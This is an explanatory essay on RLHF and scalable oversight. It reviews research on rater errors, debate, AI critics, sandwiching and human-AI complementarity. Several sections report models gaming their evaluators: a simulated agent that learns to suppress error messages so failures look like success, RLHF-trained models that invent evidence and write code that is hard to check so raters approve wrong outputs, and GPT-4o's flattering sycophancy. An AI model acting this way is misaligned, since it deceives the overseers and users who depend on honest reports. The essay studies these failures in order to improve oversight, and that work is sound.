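Paul Christiano has defended work on RLHF partly because more ambitious methods, such as debate and recursive reward modelling, need the same techniques. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems help a person evaluate another system's work. For example, one model might propose a plan and a second might name its biggest weakness. The person would then decide whether the weakness is real and how much it matters. These methods produce verdicts differently, but developers still have to learn a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive and then train a policy on it.

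Christiano's account of the 2017 project that applied RLHF to modern neural networks suggests that the method never required human feedback. He had considered using synthetic feedback, computed by an algorithm, to show that a system could learn from a practical number of judgements. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. Christiano says that before the project, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations, so they had little interest in what might go wrong once it worked.

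A critic on LessWrong started from much the same fact but was far less impressed. The critic considered "RLHF" a fancy word for reinforcement learning that left almost everything about how to decide the reward undefined. In the critic's view, it gave a person a reward button without saying when to press it, and animal trainers had been doing that for a very long time. The critic did count debate as progress, presumably because it includes a proposal for how the judge should reach a verdict.

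The critic also claimed that in practice developers hired online workers to think about each task for a few seconds. A researcher who had worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions using sources from the web, disputed this. WebGPT's raters usually had at least an undergraduate degree. They received a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison, with the model's citations to help them. The researcher estimated that about a third of the work on WebGPT went into getting these careful ratings rather than hurried ones, or about two thirds counting the work on citations. The critic accepted the correction to "minutes" but still thought the process was fairly basic.

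If the estimate is right, most of the work on WebGPT went into the part that the name "RLHF" leaves undefined. WebGPT is also hard to place in the narrow category because people gave the verdicts but relied on evidence that a model found. The WebGPT researcher agreed with the critic that RLHF is essentially a form of reinforcement learning, and that whether it aims at the right thing depends entirely on what people end up rewarding. This is compatible with Christiano's view, which is only about the training method that debate and a thumbs-up button share.

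### Which claims apply to which kind of feedback

Direct human ratings are one kind of overseer feedback, and overseer feedback is one kind of reward signal. The table sorts the argument's main claims by how widely they apply.

| Claim | Direct human ratings | Overseer feedback in general | Reward signals in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person gives the verdict | Yes | Sometimes; the overseer may be an AI | Sometimes; a program may do the scoring |
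| Unaided people's mistakes enter the signal | Yes | Depends on the overseer | Depends on the source |
| Training favours what looks good to a judge | Yes | Yes | Not when a program checks the result |
| Developers have no competitive alternative | No; they can give raters AI help or use AI raters | Disputed; weaker where programs can check the work | Close to true, if every loss function counts |
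| Developers can save a separate judge for evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Feedback from an overseer is still "human feedback" when a person makes the judgment, though the term leaves out any help the person got from AI. "Overseer feedback" is clearer when an AI rater makes the judgment.

The choice of name affects which arguments carry over from human raters to other overseers. Evidence that hurried people miss errors counts against direct human ratings, but against other overseers only if they miss the same errors. A commenter on Shlegeris's post made a similar distinction about the dangers he lists. Better oversight is meant to help when judges are ignorant or mistaken, but a model that behaves well while waiting for a chance to seize power could score well with any judge who sees only its outputs.

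## How do direct human ratings go wrong?

Shlegeris named two ways unaided people can fail as overseers. Sometimes they don't know whether an output is good, so their ratings don't steer training towards good work. They can also misjudge the output, in which case training favours work that misleads.

The second failure does more damage. Suppose 100 raters cannot tell which of the two median functions works. If they guess, about half will pick each answer, the reward model will give A and B nearly equal scores, and training will barely change the policy, so the developer will only have wasted some money. But if 60 of them pick A, as in the earlier example, A's reward score will be about 0.4 points higher than B's. If the starting model produces each answer half the time and β is 0.2, training will then raise the share of A, the faulty function, to about 88%.

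People who can't judge the substance of an answer may instead judge how it is presented, which can make their ratings wrong. Dalrymple's example was a rater who prefers an impressively reasoned fabrication to an honest "I don't know".

### Rating what seems to have happened

In 2017, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched videos of its attempts. As Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, the raters sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong movement. The raters knew what they wanted, and a second camera angle would probably have fixed their ratings.

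Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a formal model of this kind of mistake. An AI agent acts in some environment, and everything that happens there forms a sequence of states, s. The rater sees only some observations, o, such as a video or a log file. From these the rater forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that could have produced them. If G(s) is what a sequence is really worth to the rater, the rating reflects the average worth under that belief:

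G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′)

Here o is what the rater sees when s happens, and the sum runs over every sequence s′ the rater considers possible. Lang and colleagues prove that if each sequence always produces the same observations, ordinary RLHF with unlimited data favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, meaning the one whose work looks best. The same applies to DPO.

The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, comparing the policy that RLHF favours with the one that is truly best:

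- Deceptive inflation: the favoured policy looks better than the best one and has a higher average overestimation error.
- Overjustification: the favoured policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best one but is really worth less.

"Deceptive" doesn't imply intent here, since the definition mentions only the rater's errors. To illustrate overjustification, Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. Spending the full hour on last week's work would inform the adviser better but leave no time for planning. If no policy both looks best and is truly best, the one that looks best must show at least one of these failures.

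In one example, an agent installs software while the rater reads only the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points, and failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the failure by suppressing error messages. The log of a hidden failure looks the same as the log of an agent that stopped after installing the drivers.

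Suppose the installation works half the time, and a rater who sees a log with no mention of CUDA thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or hidden a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5 in total, so the rater values this log at the average, −2.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True average value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
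| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

A visible failure is worth −4 in total, so the rater prefers the silent log at −2. RLHF therefore favours hiding errors, which looks better to the rater but is worth less than logging them. When Lang and colleagues trained an agent with these numbers and a simulated rater, the agent learned to hide errors.

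In this example, a more suspicious rater would remove the incentive to hide errors, provided the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. But suspicion can also lead the agent to a worse policy. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, for 1 point, but to this rater stopping looks like −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging any error is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so it looks better than either stopping or hiding. The agent therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the rater would suspect it of hiding a failure if it stopped. This is overjustification, and less suspicion wouldn't solve the problem. Lang and colleagues show that if the installation can work but does so less than a third of the time, ordinary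 RLHF never finds the best policy, whatever the rater suspects. Stopping always leaves a silent log, while hiding leaves one only when the installation fails, so hiding always looks better than stopping.

### Working out what the rater believed

If a rater is mistaken about what happened, a developer who knows of the mistake could apply the rating to what the rater thought happened. Praise for the robot hand would then count as evidence that grasping the ball is good, even though the hand didn't grasp it.

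Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, giving the learning system the rater's exact beliefs. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of them. The system given the beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those three results to luck. It failed in the first CUDA case, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The ratings therefore determine only the average value of the two kinds of success. A learner could assign a huge value to success with suppressed messages and a low value to ordinary success without contradicting any rating. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for whatever the ratings leave undetermined in this way.

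Lang and Forré assume that raters think in terms of features, since people don't really assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer. For each sequence, a list λ records how strongly each feature is present. For each observation, a list ε records how strongly the rater believes each feature is present. A third list, R, records how much the rater cares about each feature. The true value of a sequence is found by multiplying each feature's entry in λ by its entry in R and adding the products. The rating is the same sum with ε in place of λ.

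The ambiguity disappears when the model of the rater's beliefs is what Lang and Forré call complete. It is enough that every list λ that can really occur is a linear combination of the lists ε that the rater forms. If the developer knows nothing in advance about the rater's values, this condition is also necessary.

Suppose a rater wants coding answers to have working code and a clear explanation. The rater can't test long programs, so they assume that a long program works if its explanation is clear and fails if it isn't. They therefore believe that any answer with a long program has either both features or neither. If they give a 5 to an answer that seems to have both, the developer can infer that the features are worth 5 together, but not how to divide the 5 between them. The developer still doesn't know how much the rater values a clear explanation when the program is broken.

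The developer can also include short functions that the rater can run. The rater gives a 4 to one that works but has a muddled explanation, so a clear explanation must be worth 1 point. A broken long program with a clear explanation should therefore get a 1, although the rater would give it a 5. The developer can use the ratings of short functions to work out the right scores for long programs, which the rater can't judge.

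But the developer had to know that clear explanations fool this rater. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values if there is no ambiguity to begin with. As a preliminary proposal for practical use, Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models might help build a broad enough model of what raters believe.

### More convincing, but not more correct

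Simulated raters make the mistakes that researchers give them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well real people judged a model's work before and after RLHF. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 experienced readers hired for this task had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

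For the reading task, the researchers trained a general reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares models' answers, and a task-specific one on people's judgements of arguments like these. For programs, they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest unit tests, because people in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Share of human verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people approved |
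|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the models' outputs more often after RLHF, but the outputs were barely more correct. With the task-specific reward model, raters had judged outputs slightly better than chance before RLHF, but afterwards they were wrong more than half the time.

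The raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained models' output. They used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs. These models invented evidence that readers found more plausible, and their programs were harder to follow. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its fault was easy to find. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

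Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to replicate part of the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model in the reading task never saw the passage. The policy saw only the opening, which wasn't enough to settle the answer in about 86–88% of the examples. The reward model therefore had little basis for judging correctness, and the policy had little basis for choosing the right answer, so a persuasive argument was the main thing left to reward.

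Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the whole passage, switched to a newer policy that could fit it in its input, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

The critics reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human raters. They also had concerns about the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs' length, which may have encouraged dense code. But in a version of the critique on LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. In a reply included in the post, Wen's team say they left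 out the passage to imitate people too rushed to check a long text. The critics object that the original paper never mentioned this.

The verdicts of the 45 raters are still good evidence that such outputs fool people, but weaker evidence that RLHF normally produces them. The rerun suggests that missing information was a large part of the problem in the reading task, much as it was for the people who watched the robot hand.

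### When users do the rating

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on people's approval gives a model an incentive to mislead them. They say this has already happened in products that learn from user feedback, which they distinguish from the feedback of hired annotators. Annotators usually have instructions that describe a good answer, while users can click thumbs up for any reason and are often rating advice about their own lives.

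On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and described no test that removed only the click-based signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed.

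In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer seems soon after someone reads it. A person who quits a job because of flattering advice may regret it months later, but their thumbs-up stays in the data. The user did like the answer, but it is a mistake to treat that as evidence that the answer was good.

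OpenAI also had judges outside the training process. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of trial users liked the model. OpenAI launched the update and later said that doing so was "the wrong call". Like the new training signal, the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it was likely to miss the same fault. The testers were closer to the separate judge that Dalrymple wanted, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users.

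Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this kind of bias worse. Consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. For the exact solution of the training objective, the share changes by

p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the answers that agree, m₀ is the same average over those that don't, and Z is the average over all answers. If agreeing answers tend to score higher, there will be more of them after training. With a gap of 0.4 points and β at 0.2, a model that agreed 20% of the time ends up agreeing 65% of the time. One that agreed 1% of the time reaches only 7%, and one that already agreed 95% of the time has little room to get worse. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were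 common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

Raters seem to like agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

But most sycophancy may not start with ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, they already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One model, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the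 time before preference training and 81.8% afterwards. Its agreement then rose to 93.5% after a further stage of training with verifiable rewards.

These findings are compatible with the formula, because preference training can't add much agreement to a model that already agrees most of the time. None of the three training recipes resembles OpenAI's update, which added clicks from a chatbot's own users, so we can't use the study to explain what happened to GPT-4o. The findings do suggest that a model may remain sycophantic even if its developer finds less biased raters, because it learned the habit from the example answers.

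### Would experts with more time do better?

A rater may be in a hurry, may not see everything that matters or may lack the expertise to judge it. Wen's readers had three minutes for a long passage, and the robot hand's raters had only a video. Lang and Forré point out that a person can read all of an attempted mathematical proof without being able to check it. More time, more information or a specialist would fix these problems, and AI assistance is meant to do the same.

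Other faults could affect even a rater with none of these problems. Lang and Forré note that people may not have full access to their own values, so someone who understands an answer completely may still struggle to score it. A taste for agreement may be another such fault, since it isn't obvious that more evidence about an answer would make a person enjoy flattery less.

Haste, missing information and lack of expertise are faults in how developers collect ratings, and human feedback can also come from experts with ample time. Wen's study relied on such people for its answer key. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each reading question, and people without time pressure had written the programming tests, about 34 per problem. The study therefore compared hurried human judgement with careful human judgement. Wen and colleagues didn't give the same raters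 more time, so we can't tell from their results how much of the error came from haste.

However, giving people more time to judge isn't enough by itself. Wen and colleagues trained their task-specific reward model on verdicts from people who had no time limit, yet it led to the highest error rate of the three settings. Those people had used information that the reward model didn't have when it scored arguments. A careful verdict is much less useful for training if the reward model lacks the information behind it.

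Careful ratings are also expensive, though perhaps not prohibitively. Wen and colleagues paid up to $9 for a ten-minute verdict on a program, so a million verdicts would cost at most $9 million. The supply of people may be a harder limit. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that developers will eventually run out of people they can pay for better labels. In another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he points out that AI progress lets models take on harder tasks but doesn't raise the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate. He expects RLHF to start failing around the point where models' tasks exceed that difficulty.

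## Do people judge better with AI help?

Leike's forecast concerns people who judge alone. Someone who can't check a long program or a legal argument alone might be able to with an AI system's help, and would still make the final judgment. Researchers have tested such help on well over a thousand human raters. It often makes them more accurate, but much of the gain comes from agreeing with the AI more often, which helps only when the AI is right.

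### Critics, evidence and debates

Suppose a chatbot writes that a bridge opened in 1932 and was then the longest in the world. A rater who knows nothing about bridges has to decide whether this is accurate.

A critic is a model that looks for flaws, like the bug-finding assistant in the median example. It quotes the parts of the chatbot's answer that seem wrong and comments on each, and the rater then checks the comments. Here it might quote "the longest in the world" and name an older, longer bridge.

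An evidence assistant splits the sentence into its two claims, searches the web for each and picks out quotations, with links to their sources. It may also explain what the quotations imply and give its own verdict with a confidence figure. The developer can show the rater all of this or only part of it, and that choice greatly affects how well the rater judges the sentence.

In a debate, one copy of a model argues that the sentence is accurate and another argues that it isn't, often over three rounds so that each can attack the other's arguments. The human judge reads the exchange, can ask questions in some versions, and picks an answer. Supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Experiments often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for whichever side the researchers assign, which is wrong about half the time.

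### Scoring non-experts against experts

To find out whether AI help works, researchers need tasks that their raters can't do but other people can. In 2021 AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching. It is so named because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any method except expert help, and the experts only score the result at the end.

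Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training could get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or a medical book. These non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any expert, except that clinicians can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to users who lack the software expertise to specify or check what they want a model to build.

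In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from many subjects. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a roughly 5,000-word story, too little time to read it.

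| Who answered | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model were much more accurate than the model alone or than they were unaided. But the results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each of the two groups of five because those two had outscored the model unaided, with 84% and 89%. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, feedback that nobody could give the overseer of a superhuman system, although their accuracy barely rose as they went along.

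Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and were less hopeful. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the participants' success may come from a simple rule of giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copying the model's.

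By a rough calculation, a person using this rule could score about 76%, almost exactly what people scored with the model, without checking any of the model's answers. The exam questions had four options, so a person who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%, as the unaided participants did. The model also scored 57% when the researchers simply asked it each question. If it did equally well on the questions that the person didn't know, the rule would give 43% + 57% × 0.57, or about 76%.

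The rule works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it should become less useful as models improve. It explains the results on the story questions less well, because participants there could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the text. This let them check an answer they couldn't have found in time.

### What a critic adds

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic model that OpenAI built to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Training it with human feedback was difficult because contractors who can't find a bug also can't tell whether a critique has missed one. OpenAI therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention.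 OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings and used its scores to train CriticGPT.

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review.

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors edit the critic's draft reviews. These joint reviews missed fewer serious problems than reviews people wrote alone, but were no more thorough than the critic's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's reviews, though more than the human ones. The contractors often kept or deleted the critic's comments and more rarely added their own, so they probably would not have caught a bug that the critic missed.

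A filter is still useful, because critics that find more real bugs also tend to invent more bugs that don't exist. OpenAI could adjust this balance by making the critiques longer or shorter, but McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would give the best training data.

OpenAI researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they marked down only 6% to a similar degree. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Still, unaided human raters had missed hundreds of errors.

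Nobody trained a model on the improved ratings to see whether it behaved better. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would help, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases.

### One assistant, shown in different ways

Google DeepMind ran the most detailed test of what raters should see. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues collected 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asked whether each was accurate. Their AI rater researched each sentence on the web 50 times. They took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of attempts that agreed with it as its confidence.

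The AI was right 87.7% of the time. People who did their own research were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when their answers were combined by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human vote for those sentences and the AI's answer for the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, better than either people or the AI alone. The 10.8-point gain on the low-confidence sentences added about 1.6 points overall because they were 14.6% of the total.

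The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. They gave separate groups of about 70 raters different parts of its output.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than unaided |
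| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than unaided |
| Two opposed cases, as in a short debate | About the same as unaided | About the same as unaided |

Only the display with search results and quotations significantly raised accuracy across all the hard sentences. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but they also accepted its errors, so they gained little overall. They over-relied on the AI even though the researchers had warned them, in several places, that it could mislead them. Showing the verdict with a confidence figure but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect when it was wrong.

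Quotations may help even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, because they can still be accurate and relevant. A rater who sees only the quotations has to work out what they imply.

When Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with this display, the accuracy of the human vote on the hard sentences rose to 84.5%, and the mixture of human and AI ratings reached 91.3%. The benefit disappeared in a later round, after the same pool of raters had had more practice and their individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7% on the full set. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the hard sentences, and the full display made raters less accurate. Developers can't assume that a form of help will keep working because it worked in one test.

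### Looking for reasons to agree

Raters often know which answer an AI system prefers before they start to check it. Recchia and colleagues built two experiments around this situation. They chose two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language, because few participants would know the answers. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

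In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with a chatbot and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the chatbot's original answers. Half had also read AI-written arguments for both options before the discussion. This made no significant difference overall, though these readers were more accurate on questions the chatbot got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence.

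People gave the right answer in 72 conversations despite the chatbot's wrong one. In 20 of these, the chatbot supported the right answer this time. In 40, people got the chatbot to contradict itself or worked out the answer by asking in several ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that these methods would work less well on a model that was consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All saw the AI's answer and its argument before they began. Half also received an AI-written list of points to look up. That half scored 73%, compared with 74% for the rest. The list may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to be useful.

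Another ten people did the research without any AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them outscored all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others did worse than almost everyone. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers did harm, but there is no sign here that the answers helped.

After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. For example, a rater who confirms that a bridge opened in 1932 may feel surer that it was also the longest in the world, though the date is no evidence of its length. The effect persisted in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for most of the questions they got right. They had more time and a reason to care about the answer, which hurried raters usually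 lack.

### Hearing both sides

Debate is meant to counter this bias, because the judge sees the case against an answer as well as the case for it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Across 448 sessions, debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. In another 448 sessions with a single AI adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

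Most of the difference came from the judges with mainstream views. They abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with the single adviser, compared with 8.6% with debate. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between the two was not significant.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study with similar results. It recruited 507 people for several experiments on little-known scientific and technical topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

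The rise is less impressive than it looks because each question had two possible answers and the judges in the debate group began below chance. Switching answers at random would have moved them towards 50%, and they ended not far above that. Voting worked better, with accuracy going from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers and weighted them by confidence. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate brought no further gain. Human judges made these gains, while AI judges had mixed results.

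Comparing debate with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it should. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) note in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. A real AI adviser would normally argue for the answer it favours, which is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method beat that kind of adviser. Carro and colleagues assigned the adviser's side, so their study doesn't make that comparison either. Jain and colleagues came closer, because their raters did better on hard sentences with quotations than with the AI's own verdict and confidence. Quotations also beat debate in the same experiment, although that debate had only one round.

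Accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure in any case. A judge who believes everything a mostly truthful model writes will score well, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues observe, while providing no oversight. They propose to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the right answer after the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after the AI argues for that one instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is zero, so the AI gains nothing by being truthful. This matters most when developers train AI on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines this use of debate.

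### Whose verdict is it?

A rater who checks the AI and a rater who copies it can have the same overall accuracy. They differ on the questions that the AI gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure this with two conditional probabilities:

q₀ = P(people are right, given that the AI is wrong)

q₁ = P(people are right, given that the AI is right)

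Someone who always copies the AI has a q₀ of 0 and a q₁ of 1, while someone who ignores it keeps the values they would have without help. Useful help would raise q₁ without lowering q₀, as the quotations did in DeepMind's study.

Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is being deceptive. They had 416 people answer them, took the most common answer among three raters, and tested two kinds of help. In one, the model Sonnet offered its three most likely answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage people from just taking the model's top answer. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

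| | With three candidate answers | With the question split up |
|---|---|---|
| Overall human accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong (q₀) | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Change in accuracy when the model was right (q₁) | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

People appeared slightly more accurate overall when the question was split up, but the share of all questions on which they could correct Gemini fell from about 13% to 8%. Gemini was wrong on 36.6% of the questions. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement and miss the loss of about two fifths of the corrections.

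Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. Without help, raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans in one set of questions. That share fell to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with the question split up.

Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused these differences, because they didn't run a controlled experiment. The models they used for comparison could also search the web on some tasks, while the assistants could not. However, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study, found a similar pattern. Raters saw an AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on 122 questions where the AI had little confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, though the smaller rise was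 not statistically significant.

An AI system can influence the verdict without offering an answer. Xu and colleagues also tried having an AI assistant split questions into smaller ones. When the task was to decide whether an AI in a conversation was being deceptive, the assistant's smaller questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none were about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. This help did not improve accuracy on deception.

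When Xu and colleagues split questions up, the AI also combined the partial answers into the final one. In the other experiments on AI help, a person made the final decision, so a training dataset would record the result as human feedback. But if raters mostly accept what the AI proposes, the policy learns the AI's judgement. Quotations leave more of the judgement to the rater, who has to draw the conclusion, although the AI still chooses which quotations to show. With an AI critic, the rater decides whether each comment is right but may never look at the parts that drew no comment. The label "AI-assisted human" doesn't distinguish between these cases. A developer can learn more by measuring q₀, which involves giving raters some questions that the AI is known to get wrong and comparing their accuracy with that of unaided raters.

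### Keeping human and AI ratings apart

DeepMind collected human and AI ratings separately, then used the AI's confidence to choose between them. One advantage of collecting them separately is that people can't over-rely on an AI answer they haven't seen.

The method has worked less well on other tasks. In Xu and colleagues' study, it scored 69.3% and the AI alone scored 68.9%, a difference the study was far too small to detect reliably. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and raters. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the method was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources.

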